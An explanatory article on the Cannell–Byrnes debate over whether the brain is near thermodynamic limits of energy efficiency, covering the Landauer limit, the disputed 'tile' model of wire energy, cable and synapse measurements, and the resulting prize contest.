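# Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell on the Brain's Energy Efficiency and AI Timelines

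## What Cannell claimed and how the argument unfolded

The human brain runs on roughly 10 watts. In *Brain Efficiency* (January 2022), Jacob Cannell argued that it uses not much more energy than the minimum physics requires for ordinary computing. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about the risks of AI. Cannell thought the brain's efficiency affected when artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people can do) would arrive and how fast it would improve afterwards. If evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limit, a machine that matches the brain has little room to surpass it quickly. Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher, replied that energy efficiency hardly matters to either question, and in 2023 he also disputed part of the physics.

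### Heat, bits and wires

The floor comes from a result that Rolf Landauer published in 1961. A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. To erase a bit is to force it into one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before, so that two possible states become one. At the level of individual particles, physics never lets two different states merge. If the bit no longer holds the difference, the surroundings must, and they hold it as extra random motion, or heat. The least heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this Landauer limit comes to about 0.018 electronvolts, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (An electronvolt, eV, is the energy one electron gains across one volt.)

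Copying a bit over an old one releases heat for the same reason. Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, notes that the two cells can hold 00, 01, 10 or 11 before the copy, but only 00 or 11 afterwards. Arithmetic erases bits as well. If a machine adds 3 and 5, keeps the 8 and discards the inputs, they can't be recovered from the result, because 2 + 6 also gives 8. DaemonicSigil (2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, states in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that adding two n-bit numbers this way requires the energy of n erasures. For 8-bit numbers, that is about 0.14 eV.

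Brains and ordinary chips are irreversible computers, meaning that they discard information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it would erase nothing and in principle need not release any heat. But it has to store the information an irreversible computer would discard, and it cannot erase small errors as it runs, so noise builds up until the machine corrects it, which does erase information. In the comments under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell described the field of reversible computing as, to a first approximation, one researcher (Michael Frank) and some graduate students.

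Real machines use far more than 0.018 eV per bit, partly because of thermal noise. By Cannell's figures, a switch using 0.02 eV gives the wrong state 49% of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate falls to about 1%. He assumes that reliable switching takes 1 eV, about fifty times the Landauer limit.

Sending signals along wires also takes energy. A chip sends a bit by changing the voltage on a wire, so charge has to flow in or out. A nerve fibre lets ions flow through its membrane and then pumps them back. In both cases, the energy grows with the distance the signal travels. Brains and chips are mostly wiring by volume, and Byrnes thinks interconnect (the wiring in a chip) may account for most of the power a chip draws.

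*Brain Efficiency* gives an example of how much energy moving data can take. Suppose a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI) has to simulate a network the size of a brain, and the strengths of the network's connections fill 10¹⁵ bits of memory 3 centimetres away. Reading them all once takes about 3,000 joules, so reading them a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this because it stores and uses each strength in the same place, at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about ten thousand times fewer outputs than connection strengths.

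### The thesis and its qualifiers

Cannell concluded that the brain, given its size, is probably within about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency. He based this on estimates that the brain needs at least about 1 watt to send reliable signals along its wiring and between 0.1 and 1 watt for its synapses, compared with the 10 watts it uses. He also concluded that the brain is within a few orders of magnitude of the limit regardless of size, and that a designer could close that larger gap only by shrinking the brain to shorten its wires.

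Cannell added conditions in the post's closing summary, where he wrote that the brain is about as efficient as any *conventional* learning machine can be, given 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres and roughly 10 billion moments of experience to learn from. "Conventional" excludes reversible and quantum computers. Cannell granted in a footnote that these could be much more energy-efficient, but he expected nobody to build a brain-sized one until well after AGI had arrived on ordinary chips.

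Cannell derived the brain's radius from its need for cooling, which is one of the weaker steps in his argument. He calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, running at the same power, would reach around 1,180 kelvin if it could shed heat only by radiation. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* objected that neither brains nor chips cool mainly by radiation, and that a circulating fluid can carry heat from a small computer to a large radiator. One calculated that water moving at 100 metres per second through a pipe with a cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts.

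Cannell also attributed the brain's slowness to energy, and this argument is better supported. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. He reasoned that the same circuit would draw about 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and about 10 megawatts at a billion.

Cannell deliberately limited the comparison to tasks that mattered to evolution, such as seeing. He agreed that the brain's circuits are quite inefficient at multiplying large numbers. He also excluded the methods that people learn and pass on, in science or programming for instance, which he thought were still changing fast.

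Cannell later set out to refute a figure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient than ...". He reasoned that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before they can fire again. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) rounds half a million up to six orders of magnitude. He had estimated in 2022 that a gap of that size would let chips keep improving for perhaps two decades after they matched the brain.

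Cannell's figure of one order of magnitude and Yudkowsky's of six may not contradict each other, because it isn't clear that they were comparing the brain to the same limit. Yudkowsky wrote of the thermodynamic limit without saying what kind of machine he had in mind. Cannell inferred that he meant conventional machines, because ion pumping would be irrelevant to a comparison with exotic ones. That is a fair reading, but still a guess. The choice of limit matters a great deal. For a single 8-bit multiplication, roughly the work Cannell ascribes to one of the brain's more precise synapses, DaemonicSigil gives a thermodynamic minimum below 0.32 eV, while Cannell's analog estimate is about 6,000 eV, more than four orders of magnitude higher.

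In April 2023 Cannell boiled his position down to six claims, which now stand in Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023):

1. Computers consist of smaller computers, down to elements ("tiles") a few nanometres across. Shrinking them further would take very exotic technology.
2. At that scale the Landauer energy is also the level of the thermal noise, so computing that is both reliable and fast costs a good multiple of it.
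3. A wire is a computer too, one whose output equals its input, moved some distance. Reversible wires, such as optical links, are too big or too slow for brains and chips to use.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory but pay heavily in size and speed.
5. The brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers, meaning that a designer could hardly improve its size, speed, heat or energy use without giving up some of another.
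6. Chips are approaching the same frontier from a different direction, and their shrinkage is nearly over.

The list originally had only the first four claims. A commenter pointed out that none of them mentioned the brain, and Cannell added the last two. The physicists mostly criticized the third claim, because Cannell's minimum for the energy of a wire depends on treating it as a chain of tiles, each of which uses energy to pass the bit on.

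### From a post to a prize

Cannell is a programmer who says in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that he has put almost all his effort into neuroscience, deep learning and graphics programming. A former collaborator recalls in the comments that their joint research project became vast.ai, a service that rents out GPUs. Byrnes has a doctorate in physics, with coursework in semiconductors and thermodynamics, and is named on a transistor patent ("a pretty weird one", he says). Both think that the cortex and the regions it works with form a general-purpose learning system, but they disagree about whether it does anything that today's deep learning does not. Byrnes thinks it does.

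*Brain Efficiency* went up on 6 January 2022, and both parts of the later argument first appeared in its comments. Byrnes doubted that hardware as efficient as the brain had to come first, since people are willing to run a wasteful algorithm on a huge bank of GPUs. Cannell replied that in his model, too, the missing piece was knowledge of algorithms. Another commenter called the formula for wire energy "so non-physical I had to look it up". Byrnes added that he was also a physicist and the formula had seemed wrong to him too, but he had not bothered to look into it.

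The argument about physics resumed fifteen months later, on 24 April 2023, when Cannell published *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, in which he called Yudkowsky "completely out of his depth" on the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil posted a rebuttal eight hours later, pointing out that moving a bit doesn't require erasing it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine may need 1 eV to hold a bit securely, but it can recover part of that energy when it erases the bit, and the Landauer limit requires it to dissipate only kT ln 2. Cannell had dismissed reversible wires because optical parts are bulky and superconductors impractical. Those are engineering problems, and DaemonicSigil thought it misleading to present them as if they were thermodynamic limits.

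Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computers. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" and had sometimes left the qualifier off. But he did not agree that his case against Yudkowsky needed a stronger claim. If someone warns that next week's nuclear test will set the atmosphere on fire, he wrote, it is enough to show that this test will not, without ruling out every future device that might. The analogy works for an AI limited to the chips it was trained on, but it is weaker for one that has time to design new hardware. Three days later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell (2023) rewrote part of his argument and responded to DaemonicSigil again.

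Gietelink Oldenziel had announced the prize on 26 April. He had been impressed by *Brain Efficiency* since it came out, was puzzled that so few people discussed it, and said he could not assess it himself. Cannell offered to match the $250. Under the contest rules, Gietelink Oldenziel would judge only whether an entry engaged seriously with the technical claims and moved the debate forward, not who was right. At that stage he did not think DaemonicSigil's post had done so, because it seemed to him to fall back on the possibility of exotic reversible machines.

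Byrnes first commented only to say that the quarrel about wires was "not to be a crux for anything" and that he did not want to spend time on it. Gietelink Oldenziel encouraged him to share what he knew anyway, and he agreed. He and Cannell exchanged about fifteen comments before Byrnes withdrew, and on 21 June he published his side of the argument. He thanked Cannell for his patience, repeated that none of it mattered for the risk from AI, and declined to restate the tile model in his own words because he did not understand it. His objections rest on standard circuit theory and can be checked on their own, but he made them without having reconstructed Cannell's reasoning.

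The contest drew more than a hundred detailed comments. On 24 July Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, named four winners: Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, a user called spxtr, and Byrnes. Each received $150. Cannell helped fund these prizes for his critics, along with Eli Tyre and the organiser. DaemonicSigil won for a second, longer post on the time and energy it takes to erase a bit, and spxtr for comments that included a worked example of a real coaxial cable. Erdil had first suggested testing the claimed limit on a cable, and kept pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. The organiser praised Byrnes for his patience and open-mindedness.

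The money was a reward for new and substantial technical argument, not a judgment on the physics. Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but he was now "much more skeptical". He had not realised how far Cannell's view departed from established physics, and he thought the tile model was "likely invalid", or at least needed to be stated much more explicitly and peer reviewed. He still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy sensible and important.

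## What theory says about the least energy a wire needs

### The tile model

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell derives the minimum energy for a wire from the chain of tiles and his figure of 1 eV for a reliable bit. A tile has to overwrite its old bit to accept a new one from its neighbour, so the wire uses 1 eV per tile to carry a bit along its length.

Cannell used the electron's de Broglie wavelength, the length of the wave that quantum mechanics associates with a moving electron, as the length of a tile. At an energy of 1 eV this is about 1.2 nanometres, which he rounded to 1. At 1 eV per nanometre, a wire needs 160 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (fJ/bit/mm, where a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which Cannell rounded to 100. For a wire running at 0.1 volts he gave about 10 fJ/bit/mm, though such a wire makes more errors and needs extra circuits to correct them. Electrons at this lower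 energy also have a longer wavelength, about 3 nanometres by his own figure, so his rule would give about 5 fJ/bit/mm.

In 2023 Cannell gave Byrnes another reason for counting energy separately for every tile. He argued that a wire must deliver 1 eV to the device at its far end, but its first half must also deliver 1 eV to its second half, which makes 2 eV in all. He divided each half again, until the pieces were one wavelength long. This argument counts the same energy repeatedly unless each piece uses up the energy it receives and supplies fresh energy of its own. A row of dominoes works that way, because each domino falls with energy that somebody stored by standing it up, but Byrnes denied that a metal wire does.

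### The cost of charging a wire

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes starts from ordinary circuit theory. A wire and the conductors near it form an unintended capacitor, which stores charge whenever their voltages differ. To change the signal, a chip has to charge or discharge this capacitor, and the energy it loses is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Designers can do little to reduce C. It depends on the insulating material and on how close the wires are relative to their thickness, so shrinking everything together leaves the capacitance per millimetre unchanged. They can save far more energy by lowering the voltage, because halving it cuts the loss to a quarter.

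The minimum voltage depends on whether it has to work a switch or only carry a message. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which a voltage raises or lowers. Heat always carries a few electrons over the barrier, and at room temperature it takes about 60 millivolts to cut this leak by a factor of ten. Byrnes allows 20kT/q, or about 500 millivolts, where q is the charge of one electron. That is enough to cut the leak by a factor of more than 100 million.

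A wire only needs a voltage that stands out from its thermal noise. The noise is roughly √(kTZf), where f is the range of frequencies the receiver detects and Z is the wire's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a signal on it. With 3 gigahertz and 100 ohms, the noise is about 0.035 millivolts. Multiplying by 20 for safety, as he did for the transistor, gives 0.7 millivolts.

Chips use the higher voltage for both jobs because that is by far the easiest way to build them. The wires therefore run at about 700 times the voltage they need. Because energy loss scales with the square of the voltage, they lose nearly six orders of magnitude more energy than necessary.

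Byrnes also estimated how much energy wires should use if designers carry on this way. He assumed 500 millivolts and that half of all bits differ from the one before, and he set the capacitance slightly below the best that Intel achieves, to allow for progress. The result is about 11 fJ/bit/mm, which is close to Cannell's range of 10 to 100. Byrnes's model agrees with real chips about as well as Cannell's does, but it implies that the losses could fall enormously. Cannell regarded his own model's agreement with real chips as strong evidence for it.

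### A suspicious coincidence

Cannell had a more specific reason for thinking the agreement was no accident. In the original 2022 comments, a critic estimated the capacitance of a chip wire from its geometry at 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, so charging it to 1 volt takes about 70 fJ/mm. Cannell pointed out that his tiles, which hold one electron per volt per 1.23 nanometres, have the same capacitance per metre. He put the probability of getting the same number by chance at "essentially epsilon", or next to nothing.

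He also said that using the exact wavelength of 1.23 nanometres brought his energy figure down to 81 fJ/mm, even closer to the critic's 70. But 1 eV per 1.23 nanometres is 130 fJ/mm. The figure of 81 appears only if one rounds 1 eV down from 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules to 10⁻¹⁹. A factor of two is trivial in estimates this rough, but the rounding made the two figures look closer than they were.

The match in capacitance also holds only near 1 volt. At 0.1 volts the electron's wavelength is about 3.9 nanometres, and the same calculation (one electron per tile) gives a capacitance three times as high, whereas the capacitance of a real metal wire does not depend on its voltage. Byrnes attributed the coincidence to dimensional analysis, because formulas that combine similar physical constants into the same units often give similar numbers, even when one of them describes the wrong process.

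### A wire at 10 millivolts

During their exchange, Byrnes challenged Cannell to find the mistake in a simple example. Take a coaxial wire, which has a metal core inside a metal tube, with a vacuum between them and a tube ten times as wide as the core. The sender sets the core to +10 millivolts for a 1 and −10 millivolts for a 0, and the receiver measures the voltage at the other end. Charging the core from zero takes

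½CV² = πε₀V²L / ln 10,

where L is the length and ε₀ is the electric constant, 8.9 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. This comes to 0.0012 fJ/mm, about 60,000 times less than Cannell's 81. The formula contains neither the core's resistance nor its thickness. They affect how long the signal takes, but the core could be a nanometre wide as long as it still conducted like ordinary metal.

Cannell asked why real wires use so much more energy than this when a whole industry is trying to make them efficient. Byrnes answered that the wire has to switch a transistor at its end, and 10 millivolts is too little to do that.

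Cannell's other objection was that Landauer's analysis sets a minimum energy for a bit, whatever its voltage. At 10 millivolts, a bit of 1 eV takes about a hundred electrons, which he thought too many for a nanowire. Byrnes replied that a cubic nanometre of copper contains about 90 mobile electrons. A long wire, at least, also stores enough energy. By Byrnes's formula, the wire stores about 7.5 eV per millimetre, so one millimetre holds several times the energy Cannell required.

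A very short wire would probably need a higher voltage, because one micrometre would store only 0.0075 eV, less than the typical thermal energy kT of 0.026 eV. Byrnes more or less allowed for this in a footnote, where he said he could imagine that every bit needs up to 20kT, about 0.5 eV, however far it travels. That is the same order of magnitude as Cannell's 1 eV, but Cannell applies his figure to every nanometre and Byrnes applies his at most once to the whole wire, so for a millimetre of wire their figures differ by a factor of about a million.

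If there is such a fixed minimum energy, however, a typical chip wire's energy use cannot fall by six orders of magnitude. Byrnes estimates that a wire 100 micrometres long uses about 7,000 eV per bit today. A minimum of 0.5 eV would limit the improvement to about four orders of magnitude, which is still far more than the tile model allows.

### Whether noise builds up along the way

Cannell defended the energy requirement per nanometre by arguing that every tile picks up thermal noise. A bit with little energy to spare soon becomes unreadable, he said, unless each tile erases the noise as it passes the bit on, and erasing takes energy. A wire could avoid this only if it were perfectly isolated from its surroundings.

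Byrnes answered that neighbouring tiles never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase between them. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, a signal moving at half the speed of light crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises practically at once along the whole wire. Copying has to release heat only when it reduces the number of possible states, and two neighbouring points on this wire are always in state 00 or 11. He compared the tile model to treating every atom in a memory chip's capacitor as a separate bit, which would mean that storing a single bit takes billions of copying operations.

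As Cannell pointed out, a long cable can hold several bits at once, one after another along its length. But at a billion bits per second, each bit takes up roughly 20 centimetres of cable, not a nanometre.

Byrnes thought that if noise accumulated as Cannell described, it should appear in the standard formulas for electrical noise, which engineers have tested for decades. Those formulas depend only on a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance. He imagined two wires of equal resistance, one with many mobile electrons that collide often and the other with few that rarely collide. Nobody could tell them apart with ordinary electrical equipment, so he saw no way that the electrons' wavelength or the distance between collisions could determine the energy needed per bit.

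DaemonicSigil reached a similar conclusion from information theory. Under Claude Shannon's formula, a noisy channel can carry at most B log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second, where B is the range of frequencies, S the signal power and N the noise power, which is kTB for thermal noise. Dividing the signal power by this rate gives the energy per bit. As the signal gets weaker, this energy falls towards the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 for the entire line.

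Ege Erdil objected that this reasoning would apply equally to a beam of light, so it left out the energy that electrons lose in a resistive metal. He expected a wire to lose some energy per unit of length. DaemonicSigil agreed that resistance adds such a loss, but said that its size depends on the cable, and estimated about kT per foot for a typical coaxial cable. Cannell's figure was similar, but for every nanometre. DaemonicSigil's estimate is for long cables. On a chip, the whole wire charges and discharges for each bit, so Byrnes's formula applies.

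Erdil found the tile model "unphysical and very strange", but for a while he still suspected that something would go wrong if anyone tried to beat Cannell's figure by a large factor. Nobody in the exchange derived such an obstacle from the physics of wires. Byrnes's argument uses only well-tested formulas and gives a specific reason why actual chips use so much more energy, so his theoretical case is much stronger.

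### Where the tiles came from

Cannell took the tile model from papers by the semiconductor researchers Cavin and Zhirnov, and asked his critics several times whether they thought those papers were wrong. A commenter on *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* answered that the papers are fine but model something else.

As the commenter reads Cavin and Zhirnov, they describe an imaginary processor at the limit of miniaturisation, with switches and wires packed as tightly as possible, each about one tile in size. Every switch has to send its output to around four others along a short branching wire. Quantum mechanics spreads an electron over that whole wire, so a single electron may not reach the intended input. Cavin and Zhirnov calculate how many electrons are needed for each input to have a better than even chance of detecting one, which comes to roughly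 one switching energy per tile of wire. This energy goes into making four copies of a bit. It grows with the number of tiles because each extra copy needs a little more wire, and because a longer wire spreads the electrons more thinly.

The same commenter said that Cavin and Zhirnov use the same capacitance formula as Byrnes for long wires. This weakens Cannell's argument, because it would mean that his main source does not apply the energy per tile to the wires he was discussing. The user spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, also thought that Cannell had misread the papers. Cannell replied that the papers certainly use Landauer's principle to set the energy of a bit. That can be true even if a long wire does not need that much energy for every nanometre of its length.

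Cannell replied to Byrnes's post that his own use of the word "fundamental" was regrettable and that he had meant a trade-off between size and energy. If a wire uses up the energy of its bits as it passes them along, it needs at least the energy of one bit for each step, and the length of a step depends on the design. In a computer made of dominoes, it is the distance between dominoes. In the densest possible electronics, which store a bit in a single electron, it is about a nanometre. He agreed that single electrons are a wasteful way to send signals, and that larger carriers such as electromagnetic waves waste much less energy but take up more room. He also suggested that a carbon nanotube, in which electrons travel much further between collisions than in copper, might need about 0.1 fJ/bit/mm, though it would be slower.

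This version is easier to defend, but it no longer establishes a minimum energy for the metal wires in ordinary chips. The commenter welcomed the clarification and thought Cannell was "walking back" some of his stronger statements. The hard part of using Byrnes's 10-millivolt wire is building a switch that responds to such a small voltage. Size is not the obstacle, since the wire could in principle be only ten nanometres across.

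### Erasing a bit reliably

The other theoretical dispute is over the 1 eV figure, which Cannell supported with a paper by Michael Frank, a reversible-computing researcher. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that in the relevant passage Frank only temporarily assumes that a machine throws away all the energy that represents a bit. Cannell replied that conventional computers do throw away all of that energy.

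In the longer post that won a share of the prize, DaemonicSigil simulated an erasure to see how little energy it could take. A stored bit needs a high energy barrier between its two states, perhaps 50kT, or heat will flip it. The simplest way to erase the bit is to push the particle representing it over the barrier, which takes nearly the barrier's full height in energy whenever the particle starts on the wrong side. But the barrier is needed only while the bit is being stored, so DaemonicSigil's procedure gradually lowers it, then gradually forces the particle into the 0 state. In the simulation this used about 0.81kT, close to the minimum of 0.69kT, and failed once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A version that left the barrier up used about 20kT.

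The low-energy procedure took about 1,200 times the model's basic unit of time, which reflects how often heat makes the particle jump between states. DaemonicSigil suggested that a computer could make up for this slowness by sending its unwanted bits to many erasers working in parallel.

Cannell objected that a barrier is also made of particles. He argued that lowering it reliably means moving another bit, which the machine must either keep track of or spend about 40kT of energy to erase. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, whatever the stored bit's value, so its position holds no information that needs erasing. Landauer's analysis also relies on raising and lowering energy levels, so the objection, if right, would apply to it too.

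Cannell had quoted Frank as saying that any reliable, irreversible device must use about 1 eV per operation, "full stop, end of story". Frank later joined the discussion and explained that he had been talking about conventional designs, which discard the energy of the signal. More complicated procedures can in theory come closer to kT ln 2, generally by taking longer. But he warned that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanism, which can be substantial. DaemonicSigil's simulation leaves it out too, since it assumes that something outside the model moves the energy levels without using any energy of its own.

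So 1 eV is a sensible figure for a fast, conventional machine, but the laws of thermodynamics don't require it. For wires, the choice of figure matters much less than the argument about tiles, because if a wire had to erase a bit every nanometre, it would still use about 3 fJ/bit/mm even at kT ln 2 per erasure.

### Switches that need less voltage

To get the savings Byrnes describes, a chip would need transistors that respond to about a millivolt, or some way to raise the voltage just before it reaches them. He credits this view of the problem to Eli Yablonovitch, a Berkeley professor whose research centre received $50 million over ten years from the US National Science Foundation to work on it. Byrnes takes the grant as evidence that the physics has survived expert scrutiny. That is reasonable, but the grant doesn't show that anyone can manufacture the devices.

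One approach keeps ordinary transistors and puts a tiny voltage converter in front of each. In a design from a group at IBM, the incoming voltage makes one piezoelectric block change shape and squeeze a second one, which produces a higher voltage. A 500-fold increase in voltage would eliminate more than 99.99% of the losses in the wires, although charging the transistor would take as much energy as before. IBM seems to have abandoned the project. Some ferroelectric materials can also amplify a voltage, and Byrnes thought the theory behind them was probably sound.

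The alternative is a new kind of switch. A microscopic mechanical lever could open and close a contact. Because the lever can carry the charge of a thousand electrons, half a millivolt would move it as firmly as 500 millivolts moves one electron. However, levers may be slow, wear out or stick. Tunnelling transistors control whether electrons can pass through a barrier, instead of changing how many have the energy to get over it. Byrnes guessed that these work in theory. He also mentioned magnetic switches, which are fast, but their on and off states do not yet differ enough.

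Cannell predicted that none of these would beat his limit for dense wiring on a chip unless it involved reversible computing. Byrnes thought that at least some of them faced no fundamental obstacle, but in 2023 he did not particularly expect any of them to reach commercial chips. A factory would have to make billions of the devices on every chip cheaply, with hardly any defects, and without damaging the rest of the chip.

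A limit for today's kind of chip can therefore be useful for forecasting even if physics allows something far more efficient. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates an upper bound on the efficiency of processors built with CMOS, the standard transistor technology. The estimate includes losses in the wires but does not cover technologies that might replace CMOS.

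## What measurements of cables, chips and synapses show

### Wires on chips

Cannell's best evidence is that his formula gives about the right energy for real chips. It predicts 10 to 100 fJ/bit/mm, and one of the designs he cites in *Brain Efficiency*, a 2013 design with a deliberately low signal voltage, needs 40.4. He wrote that he often calculated such values from his model before finding the published ones.

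The successful predictions of Cannell's model are some evidence for it, but Byrnes's circuit theory fits ordinary chips about as well, so measuring such chips can't show which model is right. Finding out requires measuring a wire for which the two models make different predictions, such as a thick, well-insulated cable.

Cannell told Byrnes he would change his mind if shown a single conventional wire that had been measured using "confidently less" than 2 fJ/bit/mm at room temperature. That threshold was already below the range in his post. He had also started to use a longer tile for thicker wires, equal to the distance an electron travels between collisions (about 40 nanometres in copper) instead of the electron's wavelength. Letting the tile length vary with the wire makes the model harder to refute, because a low measurement can always be explained by assuming a longer tile.

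### Ethernet and coaxial cable

Thomas Kwa, a commenter on *Brain Efficiency*, pointed out that Ethernet sends 10 gigabits per second through 100 metres of copper cable with 2 to 5 watts at each end. At 5 watts, that is 5 fJ/bit/mm, about a fiftieth of what the tile formula gives for the cable's 2.5 volts. This figure is still above 2 fJ/bit/mm, but it includes the electronics' power at both ends, so the copper itself must use less.

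Cannell replied that a signal could travel farther in a much larger wire before it needed more energy, and that thick insulation would extend the distance a little more. He thought such wires took up too much room to be useful inside a chip or a brain.

Byrnes proposed sending 40 gigabits per second through 30 metres of a newer type of Ethernet cable, coiled inside an insulated box, and measuring the heat. At 2 fJ/bit/mm, the cable would give off 2.4 watts. But Byrnes calculated from the cable's voltage and impedance that the sender puts at most 0.05 watts into it, and the cable can't give off more than it receives. He warned that he might have misread the specifications.

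In reply, Cannell looked up some products, including a 15-metre cable that he knew only from a second-hand description. It uses 0.5 watts to carry 40 gigabits per second. He rounded its energy to 1 fJ/bit/mm and took it as support for his model, but the exact figure is 0.83, less than half his threshold. He doubted that the cable reached full speed at that length, but even at half speed it would use only 1.7 fJ/bit/mm.

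*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reprints the most detailed example, which came from spxtr. It uses the published specifications of a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. A 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz reaches the far end with 94 milliwatts, and the cable turns the other 906 into heat. The cable can carry about 160 gigabits per second by Shannon's formula, assuming thermal noise at 100 °C. At that rate it loses about 0.06 fJ/bit/mm, less than a thirtieth of Cannell's threshold.

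The figure of 160 gigabits per second is a calculated capacity, and nobody measured a link running at that rate. To achieve it, a receiver would have to distinguish some 60,000 signal levels. But the argument doesn't depend on reaching that rate, because with the same heat loss the cable would beat 2 fJ/bit/mm at any rate above about 4.5 gigabits per second, less than 3% of the calculated maximum. By spxtr's estimate, ten or a hundred times as much noise would raise the loss only slightly.

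Cannell objected that real coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 fJ/bit/mm. He suspected that spxtr had left out the energy needed to set the electrons moving for each new bit. He estimated this energy at about 0.01 fJ/bit/mm, then multiplied by a guessed factor of 100 for other losses to get about 1. DaemonicSigil answered that a cable's measured signal loss already includes any such effect. Erdil, who had doubted that anyone could beat Cannell's figure by much, called spxtr's calculation "fairly convincing".

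The cable measurements are strong evidence against the tile model as a general rule for wires. Cannell's remaining defence is that his post was about the dense wiring inside chips and brains, and that a coaxial cable is as bulky as the optical links he had already excluded. Testing that narrower claim would require measuring a nanoscale wire running at a few millivolts, rather than a cable.

### Nerve fibres

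Cannell was more interested in the broader coincidence that chips and nerve fibres use similar amounts of energy to send a bit a given distance, even though engineers and evolution worked separately. He cites the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's estimate that a nerve impulse uses roughly 5 fJ to jump a millimetre from one gap in the fibre's insulation to the next. That is about twice the Landauer limit for every nanometre.

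One commenter suggested a simpler explanation for the coincidence. Anyone who has to pack many wires into a small space will settle on a similar ratio of conductor to insulation, which gives the wires a similar capacitance per millimetre. This explanation would not require a minimum energy per nanometre.

Cannell used the same formula to estimate the power needed for the brain's wiring. He multiplied about a billion metres of nerve fibre by 10 bits per second and 100 fJ/bit/mm, which gives 1 watt. If wires have no minimum energy per nanometre, this figure is only an estimate of what familiar kinds of wiring would use. Merkle's figure for real nerve fibres is also about a twentieth of the one Cannell used for reliable signals, although Cannell acknowledged that less reliable signalling might need only 0.1 watts.

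### What a synapse needs

The brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each passes on a signal once every two seconds on average. Cannell counts each signal as one to ten low-precision multiplications, so he estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. This estimate does not depend on tiles.

A synapse represents a number as an amount of electric charge, which is imprecise because the number of charged particles varies randomly. To distinguish twice as many values, a synapse needs about four times as many particles. Cannell estimates that 8-bit precision, or 256 values, requires about 100,000 particles. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes 10,000 eV, or 1.6 fJ, and all the brain's multiplications together take between 0.16 and 1.6 watts, which Cannell rounds to between 0.1 and 1 watt. He noted that about 100,000 ions also cross the receiving cell's membrane when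 a real synapse transmits a signal.

The result depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Cannell based it partly on artificial neural networks, which seem to need 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn. But in the measurements he cites from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, the average synapse has about 5 bits. By the same rule, 5 bits would need about a sixtieth of the energy. Cannell anticipated this objection and argued that the most precise synapses account for most of the total, which is true if there are enough of them. In a related calculation, he assumed that one synapse in ten was that precise.

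Yudkowsky thought the conclusion failed "a basic sanity check". Besides ion pumping, he now pointed to the roughly 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules that a synapse releases to pass on one signal and later takes back up. Each of these steps is irreversible, and he could not see how such a process could come within even a factor of 1,000 of the thermodynamic limit.

Cannell answered that a synapse does far more than handle one bit. It stores a connection's strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, passes on the result and adjusts the strength as the brain learns. He estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same. But he said he was not certain that synapses were almost as efficient as physics allows, only that they were "reasonably efficient" given the trade-offs with size and speed, which is a weaker claim and much easier to defend. His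 particle count is a minimum for one way of multiplying, and the thermodynamic minimum is far lower.

Artificial synapses allow a rough practical comparison with the brain. *Devices, Functions, and Applications of Artificial Neuromorphic Visual Systems*, a review of brain-like hardware, puts the brain at 1 to 100 fJ per synaptic signal and advanced artificial synapses at around 0.1 fJ. The artificial figure covers only the device's electrical response, and the device may not be precise to 8 bits. Most of the analog chips Cannell surveyed in 2022 needed around 10 fJ per multiplication, and those that got down to about 1 fJ had less than 4-bit precision. So engineers can build devices that use less energy per event than the brain does, but these figures don't show that they can do so at equal precision.

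Another commenter objected to counting multiplications at all. A computer might need 10¹⁵ operations a second to simulate the particles in a container of gas, but the gas is not doing 10¹⁵ operations of useful computing. Likewise, the amount of computation needed to model a synapse doesn't show how much of the synapse's activity is necessary for thinking. The commenter expected that one could remove many neurons without changing the brain's overall computation much.

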